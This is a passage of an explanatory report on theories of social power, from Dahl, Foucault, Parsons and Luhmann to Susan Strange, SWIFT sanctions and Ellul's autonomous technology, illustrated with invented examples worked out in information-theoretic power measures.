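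The panopticon comes closer to agentless power than the parish school does, because it works when nobody is watching. But somebody built the tower and somebody runs the prison. Dahl's subtraction can separate the guard's power from that of whoever decides whether the tower stands. Let x be the inmate's obedience to the rules, and suppose that he obeys whenever there is a tower and disobeys if there is none. A guard's presence makes no difference to x, so the guard's M is 0, while M for whoever decides whether the tower stands is 1. The case shows that power can work without anyone exercising it at that moment, but not that it can work without an agent behind it.

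An example invented for this report applies two of the formal measures to the inmate. In the evening he can sleep, read, write to a newspaper or tap messages on the wall, and each act reliably has its own result. The rules forbid writing to the newspaper and tapping, but the tower is empty and nobody would stop him. The prohibition does not change the transition rule, so the four acts still lead to four different results, and his empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits.

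For goal-attainment power, let the goals be the four results and let ζ be 2. Without the prohibition, he could attain each goal for certain, and his power would be log₂ (1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2 bits. Suppose he assumes that a guard would stop any forbidden act, and so never tries one. The behaviour model then gives the two forbidden goals a probability of zero, and his power is log₂ (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) = 1 bit. He loses this bit even though no guard is there, and nobody else gains it.

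The model can now include guards. Suppose a guard who sees either forbidden act stops it and sends the inmate to the same punishment cell.

| Who is in the tower | Empowerment | Goal-attainment power of an inmate who never tries |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| A guard, one evening in ten | 1.95 bits | 1 bit |
| A guard, every evening | 1.58 bits | 1 bit |

Goal-attainment power is the same in every row, which quantifies Foucault's point about intermittent watching. Empowerment depends on the guard, but even constant watching reduces it by less than half a bit, because being sent to the punishment cell is also an outcome the inmate can bring about.

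The agreement with Foucault depends heavily on the behaviour model. If the inmate attempted a forbidden act half the time when his goal required it, his power under the empty tower would be log₂ 2.5, or 1.32 bits. The agreement also depends on why he obeys. An inmate who expects a guard to stop the letter has no reason to write it, even if sending it is his only goal. One who expects the letter to get through but fears punishment is harder to model, because if "pursuing a goal" means caring about nothing else, he writes it anyway and the formula does not account for the deterrent.

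The two measures also don't depend on what the inmate actually wants, so they may not reflect how prison changes him. Suppose ten years of prison routine leave him with no wish to write to anyone. Neither figure changes if the behaviour model still predicts the same acts for each goal on the list. Training can even raise the figures. Empowerment increases as a recruit becomes more capable, even if he also becomes more obedient. If he knows four rifle movements and learns four more, his empowerment goes from 2 bits to 3, although he may perform all eight only on command.

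A modeller could include some of this by making habits part of the model's state, much as Oberman does with reliance on an adviser, and letting daily routine change them. But the modeller would still have to decide which goals count, and on Foucault's account the ranks, examinations and files helped to form people's goals too.

### Governmentality

Discipline works on individuals, but in the late 1970s Foucault turned to the government of whole populations. He used *governmentality* to mean the reasoning and techniques with which authorities direct people's conduct. In *The Subject and Power* he traces one strand of it to the Christian pastor, who cared for each member of the flock throughout life and needed to know their innermost thoughts. His Tanner Lectures of 1979 describe this "pastorship" as an individualising power that developed alongside the centralised state.

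Foucault argues that pastoral power spread beyond the church from about the eighteenth century and took on worldly aims such as health, security and a decent standard of living. The police of the time looked after urban supplies and hygiene as well as public order, and doctors, charities and families also took part. They built up statistical knowledge of the population and knowledge of the individual. Foucault calls power relations "governmentalized" because state institutions gradually organised more of them, but he denies that they all derive from the state. In the lectures published as *Security, Territory, Population* (1978), he similarly treats power as a set of procedures rather than a substance flowing from a source.

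Governing in this sense can be as mild as redesigning a form. Suppose the benefits office keeps the right of appeal but makes the form so tedious that a claimant who wants to appeal has a 50% chance of giving up. As with the false belief that appeals are hopeless, the claimant's empowerment stays the same but their goal-attainment power falls, here from 0.087 bits to 0.022.

### Power and domination

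Foucault's critics thought he could not say whether such a change is wrong. In the 1980s Taylor and the philosophers Nancy Fraser and Jürgen Habermas asked what standard he used to condemn some forms of power, given that he found power everywhere. Freyenhagen sorts their objections into five, including that Foucault had no measure for comparing better and worse practices and no foundation for whatever values he did hold. Taylor found the position incoherent, Fraser thought it ambiguous, and Habermas called it arbitrary partisanship.

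Foucault said in a 1984 interview that no society can do without power relations, and that the task is to conduct them "with a minimum of domination". In his view, power is not an evil where people can resist and the roles can be reversed. Domination sets in when the relation becomes fixed and the weaker party has very little freedom. His example is marriage in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. A wife could deceive her husband, take money from him or refuse him sex, but none of these tricks ever reversed the situation.

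Freyenhagen reads these remarks as a scale, on which relations get worse as they become harder to resist or reverse. The relation between a professor and a student is somewhere in the middle, because the student can contest a mark or complain, and student assessments may affect the professor's promotion. Freyenhagen also distinguishes a state of domination from an *effect* of domination, where a relation becomes more fixed because people accept it as fixed. The inmate under the empty tower is under an effect of domination, since he could write his letter tonight.

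This is a good reply to the charge that Foucault left his values hidden. It is less useful to a critic who wants to know why domination is bad, or how to weigh one person's domination against another's. Freyenhagen thinks the demand for foundations rests on too narrow an idea of philosophy. He also thinks Foucault would accept some domination as the lesser evil, as when people restrain a rapist, but he has to infer this from remarks on other subjects. He concedes that it is unclear from the texts whether domination is an extreme form of power or something separate. In 1983 Foucault wondered whether the distinction was merely verbal.

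The marriage example also shows a limit of counting options. A wife who can obey, deceive, pilfer or refuse has four acts with distinct results, which gives her 2 bits of empowerment. If the option to refuse were replaced by one to take permanent control of the household, she would still have 2 bits over that one choice, though the figure might rise over a longer horizon as control gave her further options. Her goal-attainment power would change immediately, provided that someone had included "run the household" in the list of goals.

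## Parsons and Luhmann on power as a medium like money

Foucault said that nobody can appropriate power as they might appropriate wealth. The American sociologist Talcott Parsons (1902–1979) saw more similarity between the two. He argued that a society has to produce power, like wealth, before anyone can divide it, and that the total can grow or shrink. He thought power circulates much as money does. The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann (1927–1998) turned this idea into a theory of communication in which nobody possesses power.

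### Is there a fixed amount of power?

Parsons first made the argument in 1957 against the sociologist C. Wright Mills, who had claimed that a small and irresponsible class was gathering power in the United States. Read (2012) recounts in *Is Power Zero-Sum or Variable-Sum?* that Parsons objected to Mills treating power as zero-sum, so that whatever one group gains another must lose. The assumption is very old, and Read mentions a Javanese tradition in which the universe contains a constant quantity of power, so a ruler who concentrates it in one place drains it from elsewhere. Robert Gilpin, a modern scholar of international relations, made the same assumption when he wrote that one state's gain of power is "by necessity another's loss".

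Dahl's subtraction does not require the total amount of power to be fixed. If two neighbours come to trust each other, each becomes more able to get the other to mind the house, so both gain power. But Read finds that nearly everyone who argued over Dahl's definition in the 1960s and 1970s looked for power only in conflicts that one side could win only if the other lost.

### Orders that pass like banknotes

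In *On the Concept of Political Power* (1963), Parsons defined power as a generalised capacity to secure the performance of binding obligations. An obligation is binding if the people who owe it can expect a penalty for refusing. The capacity is generalised if it does not depend on one bargain or threat, so that a government can call for taxes this year and flood defences the next without negotiating each separately. Parsons also required the obligations to be legitimate, meaning that people accept them as serving the goals of the whole community. A robber who takes a wallet at gunpoint therefore has no power in Parsons's sense, though he does in Dahl's.

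Power is one of four means of getting others to act. Money works by offering people something they want, while power relies on the prospect of a penalty. Influence, the subject of Parsons's *The Concept of Influence*, works by persuasion. The fourth means is to appeal to values people already hold.

On Parsons's account, people accept an official's order much as a shopkeeper accepts a banknote. The note is useless as paper, but the shopkeeper takes it because he expects his suppliers to take it from him. People likewise accept the order because they expect others to treat it as binding too. Force backs power as gold once backed banknotes. It is held in reserve for those who refuse, and the reserve need not cover every obligation. For example, a tax office with enough staff to prosecute a thousand people a year can collect from a million taxpayers if nearly all of them pay unprompted, but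 from only a thousand if everyone waits to be prosecuted.

Power circulates because each party passes it on. Voters support leaders, who use that support to make decisions, which officials carry out and citizens obey. A vote is a small amount of power, since the votes together bind everyone, including those who lost. The political scientist Karl Deutsch, who worked on the analogy with Parsons, saw this as an exchange of enforceable decisions for dependable support. Both men contrasted it with political barter, in which voters back a leader in return for one specific decision. Parsons thought no complex state could run on barter. A leader who relied only on such bargains could not respond to a drought that none of them covered.

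### Credit and panic

Banking shows how the total can rise. Suppose depositors put 100 coins in a bank, which lends 80 of them to a builder. The depositors still count 100 coins as theirs to spend and the builder has 80, so together they have 180 to spend although only 100 coins exist. This works because the depositors rarely all want their coins at once.

Parsons thought of elected leaders as bankers of power. Citizens entrust them with authority that they can withdraw at the next election, and until then the leaders can take on commitments that no voter specifically asked for. If people accept the new obligations as binding, the community can do things it could not do before. Parsons's example was the New Deal of the 1930s, when the US government took on a much larger role in the economy. Some employers lost power to the government, but Parsons held that total power grew. Without leadership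 of this kind, each new commitment merely replaces an old one, and one party's gain is another's loss. Parsons treated this as a special case, like an economy with no net investment.

Leaders can also promise too much. Suppose a government promises each of five towns that the country's only team of flood engineers will go there first. Each promise sounds as binding as before but is worth less, like banknotes when a bank has printed too many. Parsons called this inflation of power.

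In a deflation of power, people stop trusting the government's word and obey only when forced to, as nervous savers demand gold instead of paper money. The government does not have enough force to compel everyone, and each failure gives others a reason to withhold obedience, as in a run on a bank. Parsons thought that McCarthyism, the campaign of accusations of disloyalty in the United States in the early 1950s, had this effect. In his view, it destroyed the trust that political power relied on, so the total amount of power shrank as well as changing hands.

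### A minister whose orders stop working

The following figures are invented. A minister can order a border crossing to open or to close. A thousand officials have a hand in the matter, and an order takes effect if at least 600 of them carry it out. Each official does so only if he expects most of the others to, since anyone who acts on an order that then fails gets the blame. At first they all expect one another to obey, and the crossing ends up as ordered 95 percent of the time, with mishaps accounting for the rest. The minister's empowerment is

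1 − H(0.05) = 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits.

The 1 bit is the uncertainty about a crossing that is equally likely to be open or closed. H(0.05), or 0.29 bits, is the uncertainty left for someone who knows the order.

Then a rumour spreads that nobody will follow orders any more. Each official expects the rest to do nothing, so each does nothing, and the rumour comes true. The crossing now stays as it was whichever order the minister gives, so the minister's empowerment is 0. The ministry still has the same staff, budget and guards. No official has gained the 0.71 bits the minister lost, because one official among a thousand could not stop an order before the rumour and cannot carry one out alone now. The officials can now ignore orders without fear of dismissal, but this does not let any of them decide whether the crossing opens.

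The calculation reflects Parsons's point that power can disappear without passing to anyone else. It can also show power growing. If the officials came to accept four different orders as binding, and outcomes still matched the order 95 percent of the time with errors spread evenly across the other three outcomes, the minister would have 1.63 bits of power.

The figure does not measure trust in the system as a whole. On the night before the rumour the minister had 0.71 bits, the same as in a ministry where no rumour could have taken hold. Likewise, a bank that has paid every customer so far may be sound or a day from collapse. The minister would also have 0 bits if the officials had switched their obedience to a rival, who would then have 0.71. A modeller who looks only at the minister therefore cannot tell a transfer of power from a collapse. As with the swapped buttons, the figure would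 also be the same if officials did the opposite of every order 95 percent of the time, which Parsons would be unlikely to count as securing an obligation.

### Conflict and the limits of the analogy

Giddens (1968), in *'Power' in the Recent Writings of Talcott Parsons*, argued that Parsons's account was as partisan as the view it was meant to replace. In Giddens's view, Parsons set aside most of the issues that divided him from theorists of coercion, and so overlooked the people subjected to power. Suppose a government builds a motorway through a poor district. In Parsons's scheme, a community has achieved one of its goals, and residents who never agreed to it appear mainly as people who might default on an obligation.

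Parsons granted that people compete over power as they do over wealth, and he gave coercion and hierarchy a place in his theory. Gerhardt (2017), in *Confrontations and Controversies in the Theory of Talcott Parsons*, rejects the charge that he would have sacrificed individual freedom to keep society working. That may clear his motives, but Read identifies a gap in the theory itself, which could explain how the power of a whole system grows but not how that growth reaches households, classes or individuals. Read compares Parsons to an economist who can track national output but has nothing to say about median income.

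The gap matters because the sociologist Michael Mann has used Parsons's theory to describe the first states, which arose around 3000 BC. Their collective power grew enormously, but Mann thinks most of their people became trapped. Agent-indexed measures handle this case better, since a modeller can calculate a figure for each peasant as well as for the ruler. Power can also grow in ways that benefit most people. Mark Haugaard, another theorist Read discusses, argues that fair elections increase power overall because the losers keep the ability to win next time. Read adds that the losers must have a real prospect of winning.

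Other critics doubted that power is enough like money for the analogy to hold. The sociologist James Coleman, replying to Parsons's paper on influence, at first objected that influence is an effect, whereas money is a means of producing one. Baldwin, in *Money and Power*, reports that Coleman dropped the objection after rereading the paper and did not say why. Baldwin makes a similar objection. He distinguishes money from purchasing power, the relation in which a buyer gets someone to sell, and thinks political power resembles purchasing power. On this view, the nearest political equivalent of money is a symbol of office, such as a sheriff's badge, or a police uniform that lets even an impostor give orders for a while. Parsons could accept this correction without changing much of his account, because badges, like money, lose their value when people stop honouring them.

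Baldwin also doubts that Parsons and Deutsch had described anything beyond barter. Exchanging general support for general leadership is still a direct swap, like trading a truckload of mixed fruit for a boatload of assorted goods. Politics also has no unit of account. In an economy with 500,000 goods and no money, each good would have 499,999 prices, and people adopt money to escape this. Soldiers and votes are as easy to count as dollars, but nobody has agreed how many votes a soldier is worth. Bits do not fill this gap, because although a researcher can express both a minister's and a general's power in bits, the two cannot use bits to trade with each other.

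Chazel (1964), in *Réflexions sur la conception parsonienne du pouvoir et de l'influence*, objected that power rests on the command of force, exists before any law recognises it, and sets up a hierarchy. Parsons conceded part of this, calling the hierarchical side of power a crucial difference from money, and thought it made power harder to measure.

### Luhmann on power as communication

Luhmann published *Macht* ("Power") in 1975, and it appeared in English in 1979 as the second half of *Trust and Power*. He began with the fact that anyone who receives a request can refuse it. In a large society most requests come from strangers, so something has to make acceptance likely. Luhmann thought several media do this, among them money, truth and love. Power is the medium through which one person's choice becomes the premise of another's. For example, once a minister has ordered a crossing closed,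 officials no longer consider whether to close it, only which barriers to use and whom to turn back first.

Power works this way only when both sides have a choice. A guard who drags a traveller off a bus is using force, and has to both make the decision and carry it out himself. Power depends on an outcome that both parties want to avoid but one wants to avoid more. A minister who sacks an experienced official loses the official's knowledge and may face a tribunal, but the official loses her livelihood. Her salary began as a reward, but her fear of losing it now makes it work as a threat. The minister's power lasts only as long as both of them avoid the sacking. In January 1991, for example, Iraq let a United Nations deadline for leaving Kuwait pass. A military coalition then drove the Iraqi army out, but it had to fight because the ultimatum had failed as an exercise of power.

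Power can also pass through a chain of offices. The minister instructs a director, who instructs a regional head, who instructs the guards at the barrier. The minister could not personally threaten every guard and does not need to, because each office has power over how the next one uses its own. Errors build up, however. If the 95 percent applied separately to each of these three steps, the crossing would be as ordered only 86 percent of the time, and the minister would have 0.43 bits. The lower offices also influence the minister, who knows only what they report. Luhmann therefore agreed with Parsons that the total amount of power can vary, because superiors and subordinates can both become more powerful as an organisation grows more complex.

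Luhmann rejected the idea that power is a cause that somebody holds. Identifying such a cause requires knowing what the official would have done without the order, as in Dahl's subtraction. But officials often have no prior wish about the crossing, and one who already wanted it closed still acts on the order. Dahl's M is zero for that official, but for Luhmann the order still works because it makes the official's own wishes irrelevant. The threat of dismissal also depends on the cooperation of a payroll office, courts and colleagues. People credit the result to the minister because they need someone to petition and blame, and Luhmann treated this habit of attribution as part of how power operates.

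The minister example suggests that this goes too far. The crossing opens or closes according to which order the minister gives, and the 0.71 bits measure this dependence. The courts and the payroll office are also causes, but the minister's choice is still one of them. Luhmann does establish that the minister could not take this power to another job. In his theory, power is dispersed because it depends on many offices, but in each case someone still gives the order.

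### Whether power needs consent

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued in *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981) that power needs legitimation in a way that money does not. A buyer who dislikes the price can decline, so a sale can go through without either party asking whether it is right. Someone who receives an order faces a penalty for refusing, and so is at a disadvantage from the start. Only the claim that the order serves common goals can make up for this disadvantage, and the people bound by the order must be able to ask whether the claim is true. Answering them requires argument, which power cannot replace. Parsons had included legitimacy in his definition of power, but Habermas thought the need for it showed how far the analogy with money failed.

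The contrast between power and money is partly one of degree, because money needs support too. Banks could not lend if courts did not make borrowers repay. Luhmann's answer was that taking part in a procedure, such as a trial or an election, usually leads people to accept the result, whether or not anyone has convinced them that it is right. This is accurate about much of political life, but it does not settle whether a defendant ought to accept the verdict of a sham trial.

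Empowerment does not settle the matter either, since the minister has 0.71 bits of it whether closing the crossing stops an epidemic or traps refugees. But legitimacy may affect how long the minister's empowerment stays at that level, if officials who doubt an order's purpose are quicker to doubt that their colleagues will obey it.

### Luhmann and Foucault

Christian Borch compares Luhmann with Foucault in *Systemic Power* (2005). Both deny that anyone possesses power, hold that it works only on people who could act otherwise, and separate it from physical force. But Luhmann's power, unlike Foucault's, depends on a possible penalty, and Borch thinks this keeps Luhmann close to the older view of power as command and threat.

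Foucault would count the benefits office's tedious appeal form as a way of governing, but for Luhmann it is not power, because nobody has given the claimants an order and no penalty awaits those who persist. The lenders' shared credit score is not power for Luhmann for the same reason, and it is not power for Parsons because it places no obligation on the district's residents. Guzzini (2001), in *Another sociology for IR?*, traces how Luhmann began with power between interacting people and eventually tied it to a single system, politics. On that view, the residents have lost access to money, which is a matter for a theory of the economy.

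## Structural power in the world economy

The British scholar Susan Strange (1923–1998) saw access to credit as a question of power as much as of economics. In *States and Markets* (1988) she separated relational power, roughly power in Dahl's sense, from *structural power*, which shapes the framework within which states, firms and people deal with one another. Her definition of structural power, reproduced in Gwynn's *Trade as a Secondary Structure*, includes "the power to decide how things shall be done". A bank uses relational power when it turns down a customer. A body that decides what counts as a bank, or which currency settles international debts, uses structural power, because its decisions affect every bank and customer without it having to deal with any of them directly.

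### Four structures

Strange named four sources of structural power: control over security, production, credit, and knowledge, beliefs and ideas. She pictured them as the four sides of a transparent pyramid, so none is always the base. For example, a navy that keeps shipping lanes open makes it safer to produce for export, and the taxes on that production help pay for the navy. *Strangely inspired*, an article that revives her framework, also treats the four as interacting and cutting across one another. In *The Westfailure system* (1999), Strange argued that the system of sovereign states and the capitalist market economy each needed the other to develop.

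Strange developed the idea of structural power in a dispute over whether the United States was in decline. One theory held that a declining dominant power supplies fewer international public goods, such as stable money. Many writers inferred American decline from the shortage of such goods. As Guzzini explains, Strange thought this inference fallacious because the United States might be unwilling, rather than unable, to supply them.

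The financial crisis of 2008, ten years after her death, is a good test of her view of credit. European banks had borrowed dollars for short periods to buy long-term American assets, such as bundles of mortgages. When lenders stopped renewing these loans, the banks needed dollars at once. The European Central Bank could create euros but not dollars. The US Federal Reserve, which could create dollars, lent them to foreign central banks in exchange for their own currencies, and those central banks lent the dollars on to commercial banks. The Federal Reserve opened these "swap lines" to fourteen central banks, and the amount outstanding passed $580 billion in December 2008. Brazil, Mexico, Singapore and South Korea each got a line of $30 billion, but the Federal Reserve refused a request from Iceland.

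The crisis had begun in the American mortgage market, yet investors bought dollars instead of selling them. A chapter in *Susan Strange and the Future of Global Political Economy* (2016) cites the emergency lending and the absence of a dollar crisis in support of Strange's view that American financial power had endured. Her term covers the power that Federal Reserve officials held when they chose who got dollars. It also covers a situation that nobody chose, in which thousands of separate borrowing decisions had left many foreign banks needing dollars. The Federal Reserve was not entirely free in its choices, since European banks in distress would have sold off their American assets and deepened the crisis in the United States.

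### Lindblom's automatic punishment

The American political scientist Charles Lindblom described a framework that nobody runs. He had argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that business holds a privileged position in politics because governments need firms to invest and hire but cannot order them to, so they have to offer inducements. A review in The New York Review of Books credits the book with showing that the familiar view that markets disperse power and politics concentrates it is partly true but seriously exaggerated. *Politics is no Match for Business* applies Lindblom's idea to the dealings between Brandenburg's social democratic government and Elon Musk, whose company Tesla opened a large factory in the German state.

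Musk is easy to identify as an agent, but Lindblom's "The Market as Prison" (1982) argues that the market punishes many reforms automatically, with no need for a bargain, threat or conspiracy.

Suppose a government proposes to raise the tax on profits from 20 to 30 percent. A thousand firms are each considering a project that would employ 100 people. Their expected pre-tax returns are spread evenly from 6 to 10 percent, and no firm will invest for less than 5 percent after tax. At the old rate, a project has to earn 6.25 percent before tax, and about 938 go ahead. At the new rate, it has to earn 7.14 percent, and about 714 do. The country loses about 220 projects and 22,000 jobs. Firms plan ahead, so the losses can begin before the vote, as soon as firms expect the tax to pass. Unemployment rises, voters blame the government, and it withdraws the bill.

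None of the 220 firms needs to have an opinion about the tax. If one of them had invested anyway, there would have been 100 more jobs, but the government would still have retreated, so each firm's power over the retreat, as measured by Dahl's M, is zero. The next government may remember the episode and propose nothing. The political agenda then shrinks to "safe" issues, as Bachrach and Baratz described, but without anybody keeping the other issues off it.

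How much investment falls depends on the reform. If the new tax paid for roads that raised the return on every project by 0.9 percentage points, investment in the example would not fall at all. It also depends on whether firms can move elsewhere. Guzzini reports Stephen Gill and David Law's argument that the lack of a world government strengthens capital's bargaining position, because firms can play one country against another, and that welfare states and public ownership weaken it. The "prison" is therefore partly a product of political arrangements, and governments could weaken it by acting together.

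Britain went through a version of Lindblom's sequence in the autumn of 2022. On 23 September the chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced tax cuts worth about £45 billion a year without explaining how the government would pay for them. Investors expected more borrowing and higher interest rates, and would buy gilts (British government bonds) only at lower prices. The yearly return on a thirty-year gilt, which rises as its price falls, went from under 4 percent to about 5 percent by 28 September. Many pension funds had borrowed against their gilts. When prices dropped, their lenders demanded more security, so the funds sold gilts to raise cash, which pushed prices down further.

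On 28 September the Bank of England offered to buy up to £5 billion of long-dated gilts a day, and the thirty-year yield fell by about a percentage point within hours. The Bank bought £19.3 billion in all and stopped on 14 October, as it had said it would. Three days later a new chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, reversed nearly all the tax cuts, and on 20 October the prime minister, Liz Truss, announced her resignation.

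The pressure came through the cost of borrowing, and the government retreated before unemployment could have any effect. The plan also favoured business by cancelling a planned rise in company tax, so investors reacting separately can evidently defeat a tax-cutting government as well as a reforming one. We cannot tell from the retreat whether investors blocked a workable policy or recognised an unworkable one. Nobody directed the fall in prices, but one institution could halt it and chose the date its help would end.

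### Which kinds of power need an actor

Barnett and Duvall (2005), in *Power in International Politics*, offer a way to sort such cases into four types of power. They define power as the production, through social relations, of effects that shape people's capacity to control their own fate. The types differ in whether power works through dealings between existing actors or helps to make them the kind of actors they are, and in whether the connection is direct or diffuse.

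| Type | How it works | Example | Does it need an identifiable actor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory | One actor directly controls another's actions or circumstances | A bombing campaign that kills bystanders, even by accident | Yes |
| Institutional | Actors affect distant others through rules and procedures | Keeping an issue off an international agenda | Yes, though the actor need not own the institution |
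| Structural | Two social positions define each other and carry unequal capacities | Master and slave, or capital and labour | No, only people who occupy the positions |
| Productive | Shared categories and knowledge form people's identities and capacities | Classing some states as "civilised" and others as "rogue" | No |

Barnett and Duvall say that the first two types concern who governs, and the last two how actors come to have the capacity to govern. Their terms can mislead readers of Strange, because they use "structural power" more narrowly than she does. When they discuss global governance, they put her argument about American influence under institutional power, since the United States is an identifiable actor working through arrangements it does not fully control.

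Lindblom's investors are harder to place in the table. They are already investors when the tax bill appears and respond to it as investors, which suggests one of the first two types. But no investor guides the outcome through the market the way a state might guide it through the rules of a trade organisation. A Marxist could move the case to the third row by treating capital as a position in society. The table allows either classification, but choosing between them requires first deciding whether investors, as a group, count as an actor.

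Guzzini objects that writers had used the phrase "structural power" for three different things. The first is indirect control, in which an actor changes the setting of a conflict instead of confronting an opponent. The second is unintended effects, which Guzzini illustrates with Pierre Hassner's image of elephants that trample the grass whether they are making love or war. The third is impersonal rule, which does not originate with any actor. A politician can wave the national flag, for instance, but cannot control what it means to people, and its influence on them depends on everyone who continues to treat it as important.

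Guzzini thinks that one concept of power cannot coherently cover both the power of agents and impersonal effects. If power belongs to agents, analysts who add impersonal effects to it may assume that whoever benefits has power. But a small state that prospers because a larger neighbour keeps the sea lanes open is still at that neighbour's mercy. Rational choice theories avoid this mistake by calling such gains luck, but Guzzini thinks they then overlook the everyday practices that keep the same people lucky. He therefore pairs agents' power with a second concept, governance.

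Barnett and Duvall reply that governance always involves power, so separating the two creates a false dichotomy. They also misread Guzzini as reserving "power" for intended effects. He defines agents' power as a capacity to produce effects, explicitly including unintended ones. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether to use the word "power" for effects that come from no particular agent. Guzzini's practical point holds either way, since evidence of one of the three things is not evidence of the others. For example, the gilt sellers of 2022 brought down a budget without intending to, but that does not mean they rule the British economy.

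### Hubs that became weapons

States can gain control over frameworks that nobody planned. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, build on Strange to explain how. A network consists of nodes, such as banks, and the ties between them. Newcomers tend to connect to nodes that already have many ties, because a service becomes more useful as more people use it. A few nodes become hubs, which individual firms then find hard to leave. States with legal authority over a hub can collect the information that passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect").

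Farrell and Newman's main example is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks. In the early 1970s, banks sent these instructions by telegram and telex, which were slow and insecure. An American bank, later renamed Citibank, developed its own system, and rivals who feared depending on it helped found SWIFT in 1973. The service reached about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977. By 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year. Its founders had wanted efficient standards for their member banks, and Farrell and Newman describe its later dominance as accidental.

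In 1992 an international body that fights money laundering asked SWIFT for access to its records, and SWIFT refused. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury issued subpoenas that SWIFT found hard to resist, partly because it kept a copy of its data in Virginia. The Treasury then secretly used the records to trace terrorist finance. The comparison with Bentham's tower is loose, because Foucault's inmate supervises himself knowing that someone may be watching, while the customers whose records the Treasury used did not know about the surveillance and had no reason to change their behaviour.

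Iran's experience illustrates the chokepoint. Nineteen Iranian banks and 25 other institutions in the country relied on SWIFT in 2010. In January 2012 a private American campaign group accused SWIFT of helping to finance Iran's nuclear programme. On 2 February the US Senate Banking Committee adopted language that would have allowed sanctions against SWIFT. In March the European Union banned financial messaging services to the Iranian banks it had sanctioned, and SWIFT disconnected them. Lifting the ban became one of Iran's main demands in the nuclear negotiations that ended in 2015.

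This sequence is good evidence of deliberate control, because a demand and a legal order preceded the disconnection and officials on both sides described the measure as severe. It is weaker evidence about how often hubs give states such power. Farrell and Newman call their two case studies a plausibility probe, and in the second, on the internet, they find that jurisdiction over a hub is not enough without institutions that can use it. American authorities could get data from the technology companies that act as hubs, but the country's laws and its commitment to an open internet left them few means of cutting other states off.

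Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye had expected networks to develop several hubs and become less lopsided over time. Events in 2018 gave some support to both sides of the debate. The United States left the Iran nuclear agreement and threatened SWIFT again. This time the European Union objected, and in August Germany's foreign minister called for European payment channels that would be less exposed to American pressure. SWIFT still removed major Iranian banks that November. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as a bargaining advantage "in a contained system", and a separate European channel would make the system less contained.

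### Playing the game and rewriting it

A formal model can represent structure in the transition rule or in the list of actions open to each agent. A bank that can pay any one of eight foreign partners, or nobody, can bring about nine distinguishable results, so its empowerment is log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. To represent disconnection, the modeller can delete the eight payments from the bank's list of actions, or keep them and change the transition rule so that they all fail. Either change reduces the bank's empowerment to 0.

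The measure captures the bank's loss. But if the model begins once the rules are in place, no action open to the government would change them, so the measure doesn't count the government's power to cut the bank off. To count it, the model has to begin one step earlier, with the government deciding whether the bank stays connected. That choice counts as 1 bit, even if the same switch disconnects nineteen banks together. If the government can disconnect each of the nineteen separately, it has 2¹⁹ possible patterns to choose from, or 19 bits. None of these figures reflects what the banks stand to lose, which is 19 × 3.17, or about 60 bits, if all of them are cut off. To measure power over other people's power, a modeller would have to calculate the others' figures under every rule the government could impose and compare them.

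In Lindblom's case, there is no rule-maker to whom the power can be attributed. For the government, the firms' reactions are part of the transition rule. Suppose the government has two possible goals, full employment under the old tax and full employment under the new one. If firms invested regardless of the tax, the government could attain either goal, and its goal-attainment power would be log₂ 2, or 1 bit. If firms react strongly enough to rule out full employment under the new tax, it can attain only the first goal and has 0 bits. Its empowerment is 1 bit in both situations, because raising the tax still has a distinct result, unemployment. The punishment cell affected the inmate's empowerment in the same way.

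Several writers called the ability to change the rules *meta-power*. The sociologist Tom Burns and the economist Thomas Baumgartner developed the idea with colleagues in the 1970s. They held that an actor could control a social setting through the actions open to people, the payoffs attached to those actions, or people's norms and beliefs. The actions open to people correspond to the lists of actions in a formal model, and norms and beliefs correspond mainly to the behaviour model. Payoffs are harder to place because empowerment doesn't depend on them. If a government doubles the fine for an act without making it harder to perform, nobody's empowerment changes.

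The political scientist Stephen Krasner brought the term meta-power into the study of international relations. In a passage that Guzzini quotes, he defined it as "the ability to change the rules of the game", in contrast to the ability to get one's way under the existing rules. His main case was the attempt by poorer countries in the 1970s to rewrite the institutions that governed their dealings with richer ones. Guzzini objects that Krasner finds power only where somebody tries to change a regime, and so misses the power of those whom the existing regime already suits. Empowerment avoids this problem because it depends on what an agent could do, not on what it attempts, so a state that could rewrite the rules still has that empowerment in years when it doesn't try.

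A modeller can include the choice of rules, but this only creates a larger game with rules of its own. Meta-power in the smaller game becomes ordinary power in the larger one, so who has power depends on where the model starts. In a model of the SWIFT case that starts in January 2012, American and European officials would have power over the outcome. In one that starts in 1973, the bankers who founded the cooperative would have some too, because their choices shaped what those officials could later do, although none of the founders was thinking about sanctions.

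## The claim that technology develops beyond anyone's control

Some writers think that technology as a whole, like SWIFT, develops in ways its makers never planned, and that nobody can now change its course. The best-known versions of this idea, called autonomous technology, come from the French sociologist Jacques Ellul (1912–1994) and the American political theorist Langdon Winner.

### Ellul and the most efficient method

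In *The Technological Society*, Ellul (1954) used *technique* to mean any method that people have rationally worked out to be as efficient as possible, such as an assembly line, a filing system or an advertising campaign. He argued that modern people hardly choose between methods. Once experts have compared the ways of doing a job and found the most efficient, nobody seriously considers the others. Someone who keeps to an older method for moral or personal reasons loses to competitors who use the efficient one.

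Ellul also thought that technical progress leads to more technical progress. People who have never met each contribute small improvements, and each new technique creates problems that require another, as cars led to traffic jams and then to traffic lights. His two laws were that technical progress within a civilisation is irreversible and that it accelerates, because new techniques combine with old ones. There are 45 ways to pair ten techniques and 190 ways to pair twenty, so the possible combinations increase faster than the techniques do. Most combinations are useless, however, and counting them does not show which of the useful ones people will develop.

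A harder problem for Ellul is that a method is efficient only in relation to a goal. The lenders' credit score is a good way to predict defaults but a poor way to keep credit available in every district, and a lender with the second goal would rank the methods differently. If people still choose the goals, they also decide what counts as efficient. Ellul therefore needs to explain how technique changes people's goals, and Winner's book offers an explanation.

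### Drift, imperatives and reverse adaptation

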